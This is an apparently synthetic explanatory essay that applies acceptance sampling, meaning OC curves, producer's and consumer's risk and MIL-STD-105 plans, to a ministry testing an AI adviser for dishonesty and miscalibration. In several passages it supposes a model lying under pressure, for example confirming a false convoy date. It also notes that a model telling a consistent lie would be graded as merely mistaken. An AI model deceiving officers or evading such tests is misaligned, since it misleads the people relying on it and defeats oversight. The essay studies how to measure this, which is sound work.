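# Producer's and Consumer's Risk in Acceptance Tests of AI Honesty and Calibration

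## How acceptance sampling works and what its two risks are

Acceptance sampling is a way to decide whether to accept a whole delivery by inspecting only part of it. An inspector draws some items at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the delivery if the count is low enough. By chance, the sample may contain a higher or lower share of defective items than the whole delivery, so the decision can be wrong in either direction. The producer's risk is the probability that a good delivery fails, and the consumer's risk is the probability that a bad delivery passes.

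A pass/fail test of an AI model has the same structure. Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy an AI adviser, a language model that answers staff officers' questions, and wants some assurance that it is honest. The ministry can't check every answer the model will ever give, but it can ask a sample of questions, count the dishonest responses (those asserting something that the model's other behaviour shows it does not hold to be true), and use the count to decide whether to buy. If the ministry and the vendor agree that a dishonesty rate of 1% is good and 3% is unacceptable, they still have to decide how many questions to ask and how many dishonest responses to allow. Both will also want to know how often the test gives the wrong result. A test of calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, raises the same problem. Engineers at a telephone company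 worked out the arithmetic in the 1920s, and armed forces then spent decades applying it to ammunition and supplies.

### From telephone parts to ammunition

Ammunition is a clear example of why a buyer would test only a sample. Testing a round means firing it, so testing every round would leave none to ship, but if none were tested, the duds might be discovered in battle. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this example and adds that inspecting everything may also cost too much or take too long. Questioning an AI model doesn't use it up, but there is no practical limit to the questions someone might ask it, so a buyer can test only a sample of them.

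Acceptance sampling came out of telephone manufacturing. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where checking large numbers of small parts was expensive. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to find the least inspection that would still protect the consumer from bad lots. The consumer's risk was already part of Bell practice by then. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, date the concept to 1924.

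Ordnance officers adopted the method in the following decade. According to *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*, from an online textbook on sampling, L. E. Simon was directing sampling work at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey as early as 1934, and in 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of inspection tables for Army Ordnance. Those tables grew into MIL-STD-105, the US military standard for inspection by counting defects. *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024) lists its revisions, from version A in 1950 to version E in 1989. Version D, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), was mandatory for the US armed services, and civilian industry also adopted the tables widely.

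The Department of Defense cancelled the standard on 27 February 1995 for an administrative reason unrelated to the statistics. Fortini (2026), in *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling*, explains that the Office of Management and Budget had told federal agencies to prefer standards written by voluntary bodies over the government's own. The cancellation notice, *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995), referred future buyers to a civilian equivalent, now called ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, whose basic sampling tables are the same.

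A year later, the Department of Defense (1996) issued a successor, MIL-STD-1916, which encouraged suppliers to offer process controls that prevent defects in place of prescribed sampling that detects them. ASTM, a standards body that republishes the old military texts, describes MIL-STD-1916 as eliminating acceptable quality levels, the quantity on which all of MIL-STD-105 is based. MIL-STD-1916 remains in effect, but it does not transfer easily to a language model. An earlier edition of ASTM's guide excludes destructive tests and products that the buyer cannot screen, and nobody can check each of a model's future answers and remove the bad ones. The line of work from Dodge and Romig through MIL-STD-105 to Z1.4 is more useful to a buyer who wants a numerical plan.

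### The terms of a plan

Most of the vocabulary of acceptance sampling applies to AI with little change. A *lot* is the whole collection that someone decides to accept or reject. For Dodge and Romig, it was a collection of pieces from a common source, offered for acceptance at one time. For a model, it is all the responses the model would give under stated conditions of use. An *item* is the unit the inspector examines and counts, such as one response, one conversation or one task. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) lists services, records and administrative procedures among the things a buyer may inspect, and allows an operation to serve as the unit.

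A *defect* is an item that breaks the written requirement. Here, a response with three dishonest assertions counts as one defect, whereas the military text uses "defect" for each breach and "defective" for a unit with one or more. A *sampling plan* sets the number of items to test, n, and the rule for accepting or rejecting the lot. In the simplest plans, the rule is one number, the *acceptance number* c, which is the largest number of defects in the sample at which the lot still passes. With n = 80 and c = 2, the inspector tests 80 items, accepts the lot if there are two or fewer defects, and rejects it otherwise.

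Two defect rates describe what the parties want from the plan. The *acceptable quality level*, or AQL, is the rate at which a lot should nearly always pass. The *rejectable quality level*, or RQL, is the rate at which a lot should rarely pass; Dodge and Romig called it the lot tolerance per cent defective, and the 1989 standard calls it limiting quality. In newer standards AQL stands for "acceptance quality limit", a reading that Fortini describes as generally accepted. Fortini notes that the AQL is not precisely defined and marks only roughly where acceptable quality ends. The Department of Defense wrote into the standard that choosing an AQL does not entitle the contractor to supply any defective unit.

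The producer's risk, written alpha, is the probability that the test rejects a lot whose true defect rate equals the AQL. The consumer's risk, beta, is the probability that the test accepts a lot whose true defect rate equals the RQL. Common choices are 5% for alpha and 10% for beta, according to the *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) provides for people who inspect food shipments. The parties choose the two rates and the two risks, which together determine the plan.

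### One operating characteristic curve, point by point

To find out what a plan does, calculate how often it accepts lots of each possible quality. If a fraction p of all items are defects, and the inspector draws n of them independently, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = sum from k = 0 to c of C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

Each term is the probability of finding exactly k defects. The factor p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) is the probability of one particular arrangement, with defects at k specific positions in the sample and sound items everywhere else. C(n,k) is the number of such arrangements. Samples with at most c defects pass, so the sum of the terms from k = 0 to k = c is the probability of passing.

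For an AQL of 1% and a sample of 80, MIL-STD-105 gives an acceptance number of 2, so a lot passes if the sample has two or fewer defects. If the true defect rate is exactly 1%, the chance of no defects is 0.99^80, or 44.8%. One defect can fall in any of 80 places, so the chance of exactly one is 80 × 0.01 × 0.99^79, or 36.2%. Two defects can fall in 3,160 pairs of places, which gives 14.4%. These add up to about 95.3%, so the producer's risk, the chance that a lot at the AQL fails, is a little under 5%. Repeating the calculation at other rates gives the rest of the curve (the figures are rounded, so some rows are off by a tenth of a percentage point).

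| True defect rate | No defects in 80 | One defect | Two defects | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67.0% | 26.9% | 5.3% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 36.2% | 14.4% | 95.3% |
| 2% | 19.9% | 32.4% | 26.1% | 78.4% |
| 3% | 8.7% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% |
| 6.5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

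Plotting the last column against the first gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*, or OC curve. *Statistical Quality Control*, a textbook, traces the name to Colonel H. H. Zornig, who ran the Ballistic Research Laboratories at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland just before the Second World War. The chance of acceptance starts at 100% for a lot without defects and falls towards zero as lots get worse. An ideal plan would accept every lot up to some defect rate and reject every lot above it, but only inspecting the whole lot without mistakes can achieve this.

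The published table for this plan, in the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 105E*, agrees with the arithmetic. It gives a 95% chance of acceptance at a defect rate of 1.03%, 50% at 3.33% and 10% at 6.52%. FAO points out that a producer who runs the buyer's plan before shipping may pass its own inspection and then fail the buyer's, and that this happens a quarter of the time when the chance of acceptance is 50%.

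The formula assumes that the draws are random and independent, and that the inspector never misses a defect or reports a false one. Dodge and Romig stated the assumption about the inspector openly, and it is a much stronger assumption for honesty than for lamps. The formula also assumes that the lot is infinite. In a finite lot, each item drawn leaves fewer behind, which changes the exact probability, but only slightly unless the sample is a large share of the lot. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a 5% defective lot and a plan that allows no defects in a sample of 20. The lot passes 35.5% of the time if it holds 1,000 items and 35.8% of the time if it is infinite. A model's possible responses have no fixed number, so the infinite version is the natural one to use.

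### What an AQL leaves to the buyer

The ministry's good rate for its AI adviser is 1%, so somebody might reasonably look up an AQL of 1%, find the plan with n = 80 and c = 2, and write it into the contract. This plan serves the vendor well, since a model with a dishonesty rate of 1% passes 95 times in 100. But a model at 3%, the rate the ministry called unacceptable, is also more likely to pass than to fail, passing 57 times in 100. The buyer can't tell this from the label "AQL 1%".

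The military tables are indexed by the AQL, which is the producer's criterion. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains that the producer wants a high probability of acceptance at the AQL, while the consumer, who wants protection from poor quality, has to set a separate criterion at a worse quality level. The Department of Defense told users of the 1989 standard that the AQL alone does not determine the chances of accepting or rejecting a given lot, and that they had to consult the OC curve for those.

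Plans with the same AQL can carry different risks if their sample sizes differ. For an AQL of 1%, one of the standard's plans tests 13 items and allows no defects, another tests 50 and allows one, and a third is the plan that tests 80 and allows two. Their producer's risks at a 1% defect rate are about 12%, 9% and 5%, so the vendor's protection is only roughly constant. The buyer's protection varies far more. In the Department of Defense's tables, the defect rate that still has a 10% chance of passing is 16.2% with 13 items, 7.56% with 50 and 6.52% with 80. FAO's tables show larger differences. Among plans with a nominal good level of 6.5%, the defect rate with a 10% chance of passing is 22.4% for a sample of 50 and 68.4% for a sample of two.

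Dodge and Romig had come at the problem from the other end. In their lot-protection tables the consumer's risk comes first, at 10% throughout, a value they had found most useful in practice. Their worked example has lots of 1,000 pieces and a tolerance of 3%, which happens to be the ministry's unacceptable rate. An inspector can hold the consumer's risk to 10% by testing 75 pieces and allowing no defects, or 125 and allowing one, or 170 and two, or 210 and three, and so on. The consumer has no reason to prefer one of these to another. The producer does. In a factory that normally runs at 0.45% defective, the chance of failing the sample is 28.7% under the plan with 75 pieces, 10.9% with 125, 4.2% with 170 and 1.6% with 210. (Dodge and Romig measured the producer's risk at the factory's usual rate, where later practice uses the AQL.)

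They chose among the plans by how much inspection each required. Under their procedure a lot that failed the sample was inspected in full, so a plan with a small sample could require more inspection overall if lots often failed. Including those full inspections, the four plans averaged 340, 220, 205 and 223 pieces inspected per lot, and they recommended sampling 170 pieces with two defects allowed. An AI buyer can follow the same order of steps, setting the consumer's risk first, but can't use the same inspection calculation. It assumes that full inspection removes the defects from a rejected lot of lamps, whereas a rejected AI model goes back to its developer and returns as a different model.

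An AI buyer has another reason to be wary of plans that start from the AQL. The Department of Defense designed its scheme for a continuing series of lots from one supplier, with rules for tightening inspection after repeated rejections, and over a long series those rules help protect the buyer. For an isolated lot, the 1989 text recommends choosing a limiting quality and a consumer's risk, normally 10% or 5%, and using only plans that provide that protection. Buying a single AI model looks much more like buying an isolated lot than like buying one lot in a long series.

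### Changing n and changing c

A buyer who dislikes the curve can change the sample size, the acceptance number, or both. The table gives the probability of acceptance for five plans at three defect rates.

| Plan | True rate 1% | True rate 3% | True rate 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 80, c = 1 | 80.9% | 30.4% | 3.0% |
| n = 80, c = 2 | 95.3% | 56.8% | 10.1% |
| n = 80, c = 3 | 99.1% | 78.1% | 22.9% |
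| n = 200, c = 5 | 98.4% | 44.3% | 0.9% |
| n = 200, c = 2 | 67.7% | 5.9% | under 0.1% |

Raising c while n stays at 80 shifts the curve to the right, so good and bad lots alike are more likely to pass. According to the military tables, the defect rate at which a lot has a 50% chance of passing rises from 2.09% with one defect allowed to 3.33% with two and 4.57% with three. The vendor's risk falls and the buyer's rises, so negotiating over c alone only moves risk from one party to the other.

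A larger sample can reduce both the producer's and the consumer's risk. The plan with n = 200 and c = 5 allows the same share of defects in the sample (2.5%) as the plan with n = 80 and c = 2, but its curve is steeper. The good lot passes more often (98.4% against 95.3%), and the lots at 3% and 6.5% pass less often. The defect rate in a larger sample tends to be closer to the lot's true rate, so results from the good lot and the bad lot overlap less.

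The acceptance number has to grow with the sample for this to work. If the ministry went from 80 questions to 200 and left c at 2, the curve would get steeper but also move to the left, and a model at the good rate of 1% would fail about a third of the time. Cutting the sample, usually to save money, has the reverse effect. *What is an operating characteristic (OC) curve?*, a help page from the statistical software company Minitab, gives the example of a shift supervisor who thinks 52 pens from a shipment of 5,000 are too many to test. Testing only 35 raises the chance of accepting a 10% defective shipment from 9.7% to 30.6%.

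None of the five plans is adequate for testing the AI adviser. The plan with 200 questions and five allowed defects passes an unacceptable model 44% of the time, and the one with two allowed defects often rejects a good vendor's model. Defect rates of 1% and 3% are hard to distinguish by counting. In 80 responses, they produce an average of 0.8 and 2.4 dishonest ones, and chance variation can easily hide a difference of that size.

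The protection a sample gives hardly depends on what share of the lot it represents. Most people find this counterintuitive, and before the modern tables, industry commonly specified a sample of 5%, 10% or 20% of every lot in the belief that this kept the protection constant. *Statistical Quality Control* calculates how often lots that are 4% defective pass when 10% of each lot is sampled and no defects are allowed. A lot of 50, with a sample of five, passes 81% of the time, a lot of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. A producer of mediocre goods could therefore get more lots accepted by making them smaller. For AI models, the same fallacy tends to appear as the complaint that a few hundred questions cannot be enough to test a system that will answer millions. Whether they are enough does not depend on how many the system will answer, provided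 that the test questions are drawn at random from those it will actually be asked.

### Risks at a given defect rate

Both risks are conditional probabilities, calculated for an assumed true defect rate. FAO notes that the whole traditional approach treats this rate as known, but in an actual test nobody knows it. A 10% consumer's risk does not mean that a model accepted under the plan has a 10% chance of being bad.

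The share of bad models among those a buyer accepts depends on how common bad models are among those that vendors submit, which the OC curve does not show. For example, if two vendors' models are tested under the plan with n = 80 and c = 2, and the rejectable level is 6.5%, the consumer's risk is 10% for both vendors. If one vendor's models all have a dishonesty rate of 6.5%, about one in ten passes, and every model the buyer accepts from that vendor is bad. If the other vendor's models all have a rate of 1%, nearly all of them pass, and none of those accepted is bad.

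Dodge and Romig used the number of defects in a sample to decide what the inspector should do next, and were explicit that they did not use it to estimate the quality of the lot. A model that gives two dishonest responses in 80 has passed, but its true rate of dishonest responses could be far from 2.5%. It would give two or fewer 95% of the time if its true rate were 1%, more than a third of the time if it were 4%, and occasionally if it were 10%.

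## Deciding what counts as the lot, the item and the defect

Before the ministry can run a sampling plan on its AI adviser, it has to define the lot, the item and the defect. These definitions are nearly obvious for shells, but each one is a choice for a language model, and a different choice can change the measured defect rate by more than the gap between 1% and 3%.

### A stream of responses as the lot

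In an acceptance test of an AI model, the lot is the stream of responses the model gives under conditions that the contract has to specify and the testers have to hold fixed. In a delivery of 10,000 shells, each shell is slightly different, and some may be duds. But if a vendor installs one AI model on 10,000 computers, every copy has the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and only the responses vary, so the ministry would learn nothing from a second copy that it couldn't learn by asking the first one more questions.

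Specifying those conditions takes more than naming the model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists the weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, the documents it can retrieve, and the filters and routing around it. A system prompt that tells the adviser to sound reassuring might raise its dishonesty rate even if the weights stay the same. If the vendor changes any of these things after the test, the ministry receives a different lot from the one it tested.

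Once the conditions are fixed, the defect rate has an exact meaning. Suppose that request x makes up a fraction P(x) of all requests, and that the model answers it dishonestly with probability d(x). The defect rate is then

p = sum over all x of P(x) d(x)

Zhao gives a version of this formula for conventional software, which always responds to the same request in the same way, so d(x) is either 0 or 1. For a language model, d(x) can also be anything in between. In both cases, a tester who draws requests at random from the operational profile (the mix of requests in actual use) has probability p of getting a defect on each draw.

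This differs from drawing items out of a crate. A crate of N items holds some fixed number of defects, D, and chance enters only through which n items the inspector picks. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = sum from i = 0 to c of C(D,i) C(N − D, n − i) / C(N,n)

The numerator counts the samples with exactly i defects, and the denominator counts all possible samples. Their ratio gives the hypergeometric distribution, whose OC curve is called *type A*. The binomial formula gives a *type B* curve, which describes a process that produces a defect with probability p each time it runs.

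Suppose the ministry has an archive of 100 stored answers, two of them dishonest, and it tests 80 of them and allows two defects. The archive always passes, because no sample from it can contain three defects. A model that answers dishonestly 2% of the time passes only 78% of such tests, because it can give three or more dishonest answers in 80. The ministry is buying the model, not the archive, so it needs the type B curve.

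Buying one model resembles buying an isolated lot, so the ministry should set its consumer's risk as it would for one. It should calculate that risk with the binomial formula, which gives a type B curve, because a model goes on producing responses after the sale. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends type A curves for isolated lots and type B for a continuing series, but its advice on isolated lots assumes a finite pile of goods.

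### Mood's theorem and Deming's objection

A stable process is also the setting for a famous objection to acceptance sampling. In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood showed that when lots come from such a process, the number of defects in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Suppose that each of N items is defective with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the lot has D defects and that a sample of n catches x of them is

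C(N,D) p^D (1 − p)^(N − D) × C(D,x) C(N − D, n − x) / C(N,n)

Writing out the factorials and cancelling turns this into

C(n,x) p^x (1 − p)^(n − x) × C(N − n, D − x) p^(D − x) (1 − p)^(N − n − D + x)

The first factor is the probability of x defects in the sample, and the second is the probability of D − x defects among the untested items. The joint probability is the product of the two, so the two defect counts are independent.

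This can make inspection look absurd. If a machine makes 4% defective items in lots of 1,000, an inspector who tests 80 items from each lot and allows up to two defects will reject about 62% of the lots. The 920 untested items contain 36.8 defects on average, whether the lot is rejected or accepted.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on industrial quality, used Mood's result in a 1950 book to argue against sampling plans. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, recounts that Deming still called acceptance sampling a waste of money in 1986, and that he proposed a rule to replace it. Inspecting one item costs k1, and letting one defect through costs k2. An untested item is defective with probability p whatever the sample contained, so inspecting it saves p × k2 on average. Inspecting every item is therefore cheapest if p is greater than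 k1/k2, and inspecting none is cheapest if p is smaller. Under these assumptions, testing a sample is never cheaper than both. Baudin accepts the logic but says k2 is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

I think the objection is correct for the case it describes, but that isn't the ministry's case.

 

Deming's rule requires the inspector to know p, as a factory with years of inspection records might. The ministry has no such records for a new model, and p is what it wants to find out. Suppose that before the test it considers rates of 1% and 3% equally likely, so it estimates a 2% chance that the next response will be dishonest. It then tests 80 responses and allows two defects. A 1% model passes 95.3% of the time and a 3% model 56.8% of the time, so a pass raises the chance that the ministry has a 1% model from 50% to 63% and lowers the estimate for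 the next response to about 1.7%. A fail raises the estimate to 2.8%. Mood's theorem still holds at each rate separately, and passing doesn't change a model's rate, but the result changes how likely it is that the ministry has a 3% model.

*Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2021) treats inspection in a similar way. It gives the defect rate of the process a probability distribution and regards a lot as a segment of the process. It describes the historic purpose of acceptance sampling as "sorting good lots from bad". When all the lots come from one stable process, they differ only by chance, so there are no good and bad lots to sort and Deming's complaint is fair. The ministry has a single model and wants to know its defect rate.

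*On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) separates enumerative studies, which estimate how many units in a given collection belong to some class (as in pricing an inventory), from analytic studies, which provide a basis for acting on the process that makes future product. Testing the adviser is closer to analytic, since officers will rely on responses it has not yet given. The ministry can also apply Deming's cost rule after the purchase. With an estimate of p, it can compare the cost of checking an answer with the cost of acting on a dishonest one, and decide whether officers should check every answer.

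### A capability index for AI systems

Manufacturers who want to judge a process often use a capability index, which compares the gap between the process average and the specification limit with the spread of the process. In the early 1980s Ford required its suppliers to show an index above 1.5, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, carried the idea over to AI. For a rate that should stay low, such as dishonesty, their index is

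(upper limit − mean) / (upper end of the confidence interval − mean)

They estimate the interval by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the test results and seeing how much the average varies. An index above 1 means the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit.

They tried it on two industrial systems. One estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs, and its owners wanted acceptable estimates for at least 70% of images. Its estimates were acceptable for 35 of 42 images, with an interval from 71.4% to 92.9% and an index of 1.12. The other system detects credit card fraud and had to catch 98% of cases. It caught 99.1%, for an index of 1.98.

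Albertini and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, two of whom worked on these systems. All four liked the method and said they would use it. One doubted that the index adds much when performance is far from the limit, because the decision is then obvious. The same person wondered whether anyone could set a limit for problems that are "too abstract", which is a fair worry about honesty. Another said the index works only if a single metric captures everything the business cares about.

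A more serious problem is that the new index measures something different from the old one. The spread of a manufacturing process stays the same however many parts an inspector measures, but a confidence interval narrows as the test grows. With four times as many images and the same success rate, the interval for the deck system would be about half as wide and its index would be about 2.2, which the method classes as excellent, although the system would be no better. The index is a reasonable summary of how strongly a test supports a claim, but a poor way to compare two models unless their tests were the same size.

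### Response, conversation or task

The ministry also has to choose what to count. Suppose it gives the adviser 100 staff tasks, each task takes two conversations, and each conversation contains five responses. Ten of the 1,000 responses are dishonest. The defect rate depends on whether the ministry counts responses, conversations or tasks, and on how the ten dishonest responses are distributed.

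| Item | Number tested | Each dishonest response in a different task | Ten spread over six conversations in five tasks | All ten in one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Conversation | 200 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Task | 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

In the middle case, the same adviser is at the ministry's good level if the item is a response and at its unacceptable level if the item is a conversation. A contract limit of "no more than 1% dishonesty" is therefore close to meaningless unless the contract specifies the item.

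Each choice has its problems. Counting responses lets a vendor lower the rate by having the adviser break its answers into many short, harmless messages. The binomial formula also assumes that items are independent, but a model that has told a lie may defend it for the next four turns, so five responses from one conversation are weaker evidence than five from separate ones. Counting tasks comes closest to what the ministry cares about, but tasks are expensive to run and measuring a low rate takes many of them. Conversations are a compromise, though someone has to decide where they begin and end. In an example about customer support, Zhao starts a conversation with a new request and ends it with an adequate answer, a referral to a human, abandonment or a limit on the number of turns. Zhao adds that the specification must say how to classify unfinished conversations and what the model's memory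 retains from one conversation to the next.

For the adviser, the simplest solution is to keep the response as the item but test only one response from each conversation, starting each conversation afresh. If the conversations vary in length, the testers should select them in proportion to their length, or they will test too few of the responses that come in long conversations.

### A dishonest response

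A grader can't see what a model holds to be true, so a lie has to be defined by what the model does. The MASK benchmark, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, records what a model asserts when the situation gives it a reason to misstate a fact. It also includes repeated neutral questions about the same fact, to check whether the model's answer is stable. If the assertion under pressure contradicts the stable neutral answer, the response counts as a lie. This separates honesty from accuracy, and in the original experiments larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

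The ministry could adapt this by counting a response as a defect if it asserts something that contradicts what the same model, in the same configuration, asserts in each of three separate conversations that raise the matter neutrally.

Suppose the supply file says a convoy will be ready on Monday. An officer tells the adviser that the general has already announced Friday, and asks it to confirm. If the adviser says Friday here but Monday in all three neutral conversations, the response is a defect. If it says Friday every time, it has misread the file, and that error belongs in a test of accuracy. If it declines to confirm either date, it has asserted nothing and the response passes, even if it is unhelpful. If its neutral answers disagree, it has no settled view to contradict. The ministry should report such cases separately, because a model that wavered on everything would otherwise pass.

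The definition misses the most consistent deception, which matters a great deal in a defence purchase. If a model tells the same lie under pressure and in neutral conversations, it is classed as mistaken rather than lying. The definition can also class an honest answer as a lie, when the officer's remark about the general gives the adviser an honest reason to change its answer. Graders will make mistakes too. And because MASK's situations are chosen to elicit lies, the lie rate measured on them is little help in judging whether the rate in ordinary staff work is nearer 1% or 3%.

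### Overconfidence as a pattern

Overconfidence cannot be defined in a similar way. If the adviser says it is 90% sure and is wrong, it may still be well calibrated, since a well-calibrated model gets a tenth of such answers wrong. Suppose it gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 40 are wrong. A calibrated model would get about 20 wrong, so the adviser looks overconfident, but nobody can tell which 20 of the 40 errors are the excess. The exception is a claim of complete certainty, which one wrong answer refutes.

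The requirement therefore has to apply to a set of answers. For instance, the ministry could call the adviser overconfident if, among all answers with a stated confidence between 85% and 95%, the share that are correct is more than five percentage points below the average stated confidence. The calibration test then has to allow for chance variation in that share.

Defining a defect as a wrong answer given with at least 95% confidence lets a tester return to counting single answers, but the resulting defect rate does not measure calibration. A model that always says 95% and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. The first has a defect rate of 5% and the second has none, although the first is far more useful. A buyer may have good reasons to limit confident errors, but should not call the result a test of calibration.

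### Severity, and failures nobody listed

Some dishonest responses matter more than others. MIL-STD-105 divides defects into three classes. Critical defects could endanger people or stop a major system from doing its job, major defects are likely to cause the product to fail or make it much less usable, and minor defects make little difference to its use. For the adviser, a false assurance that a building is empty before a strike would be critical, a false claim to have checked a supplier's prices would be major, and a false claim to have enjoyed reading a report would be minor. The class depends on what the officer will do with the answer, so graders need to know the task as well as the response.

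Zhao builds severity into the acceptance rule. In the customer-support example, the buyer accepts the system only if the test shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations (an illustrative threshold) contain a failure of severity 3 or higher. Such failures could include false reports that a dispute has been resolved. The ministry could likewise set a separate acceptance number for each class, but allowing no critical defects in the sample gives less protection than it appears to. A model with a critical defect rate of 3.7% would produce none in 80 responses about one time in 20.

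The adviser may fail in a way nobody thought of, however carefully the ministry writes its classes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. This chance can only fall as testing continues, because each new kind of failure joins the list of known ones.

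The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the tester wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in a session is below 10%. In a simple version, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.1 after each session with one. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. If the chance is higher, the tester loses on average. In either case, the probability of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 1 in 20, so a tester who reaches it can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. That takes 32 sessions if no new kind of failure turns up, and each new kind cancels the gains of about 24 sessions. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and many starting points. The tester may check the bound after every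 session and stop as soon as it is low enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 5,001 sessions in which people used AI coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. In 97% of simulated runs, the upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure stayed above the true chance throughout, compared with the guaranteed 95%. But it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. That is a long test, and 10% is a loose bound for a ministry concerned with rates of 1% and 3%.

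The result also depends on how finely the testers divide failures into kinds. They will soon stop finding new kinds if they put all false claims about sources in one class, but they may never stop if they treat each claim as unique. The bound also does not account for harm. As Li and colleagues point out, no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected damage from unseen failures if a failure too rare to show up in a test could do unlimited damage.

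## Setting the two quality levels, the two risks and the burden of proof

Once the ministry has defined the lot, the item and the defect, it can put numbers into the requirement. Buyers often write only one, such as "no more than 10% defects", but a single number cannot protect both the buyer and the vendor.

### Why one number is not enough

If the requirement is "no more than 10% defects", the AQL and the RQL are both 10%. The producer's risk is then the chance that a system with a true defect rate of exactly 10% fails, and the consumer's risk is the chance that it passes. The two risks add up to 1, so a buyer who cuts the consumer's risk to 10% raises the producer's risk to 90%.

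Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, works through an example for a US Air Force centre that advises military testers on statistics. In it, a buyer can afford 50 trials and must decide whether to allow one failure or two.

| Failures allowed in 50 trials | Consumer's risk at 10% defects | Producer's risk at 10% defects | Chance that a system with 5% defects passes |
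|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.2% | 88.8% | 54.1% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 27.9% |

When the permitted defect rate is 10%, a buyer who wants a consumer's risk of at most 10% can allow only one failure. A vendor with a 5% defect rate then fails the test 72% of the time, and would have to reduce its rate to about 0.7% to pass 95% of the time.

Running more trials doesn't help a system with a defect rate of exactly 10%, because its two risks add up to 1 at any sample size. It does help a system at 5%, but the parties can't work out how many trials are enough until they set a second level by deciding that 5% should pass. Truett advises buyers to ask what level of performance they want to pass and what level they want to fail. If they want 10% defects to pass and 20% to fail, a test of 86 trials that allows 12 failures keeps both risks just below 10%. If the budget covers only 50 trials, allowing six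 failures gives a producer's risk of 23% and a consumer's risk of 10%, while allowing seven gives 12% and 19%. Neither option is comfortable, but setting both levels lets the parties compare them.

The ministry's two levels, 1% and 3%, should depend on what the adviser's answers are worth. Uhlig and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions*, give a simple way to think about this, which they say also works for AI systems that classify things. Let B be the benefit of each item, D the damage from each defect, and T the cost of testing an item. If a buyer tests n items and accepts a lot of N items with M defects, the lot is worth

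B × N − D × M − T × n

A rejected lot costs T × n and brings no benefit, so accepting is better than rejecting if the defect rate, M/N, is below B/D. If a dishonest answer does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary answer does good, the break-even rate is 2%. A thousand answers from a model with a 1% defect rate are then worth 1,000 − 10 × 50 = 500 units of benefit, and a thousand from a 3% model are worth −500. Quality levels of 1% and 3% make sense here because they lie on either side of the break-even rate. If the harm were 200 times the benefit, the break-even rate would be 0.5%, and the ministry shouldn't want even a 1% model.

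### Who has to prove what

A statistical test starts from a presumption, the *null hypothesis*, which stands unless the data count strongly against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *type I error*, and keeping a false one is a *type II error*. Industrial inspectors presume that the lot is good, so rejecting a good lot is a type I error and accepting a bad one is a type II error. Testers in the US Department of Defense, according to Truett, have traditionally presumed that a system fails its requirement until the data show otherwise, which makes accepting a bad system the type I error and rejecting a good one the type II error.

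| | Industrial sampling | Defence testing |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The lot is good | The system does not meet the requirement |
| Type I error | Rejecting a good lot (producer's risk) | Accepting a bad system (consumer's risk) |
| Type II error | Accepting a bad lot (consumer's risk) | Rejecting a good system (producer's risk) |

Suppose a contract for the adviser allows "a type I error of 5% and a type II error of 20%". To an industrial statistician, this means that an unacceptable model passes one time in five. To a defence tester, it means that an unacceptable model passes one time in 20 and a good one fails one time in five. Statisticians usually write alpha for the type I error, so "alpha = 0.05" is just as ambiguous. The labels are easy to confuse. Truett warns about them, yet at one point gives a single plan two consumer's risks and no producer's risk.

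The choice of presumption can also change the result of the test if the tester controls only the type I error. Say the ministry asks 80 questions and wants a type I error of at most 10%. A tester who presumes the adviser good needs the smallest acceptance number at which a 1% model fails no more than 10% of the time, which is two. A 3% model then passes 57% of the time. A tester who presumes the adviser bad needs the largest acceptance number at which a 3% model passes no more than 10% of the time, which is zero. A 1% model then fails 55% of the time.

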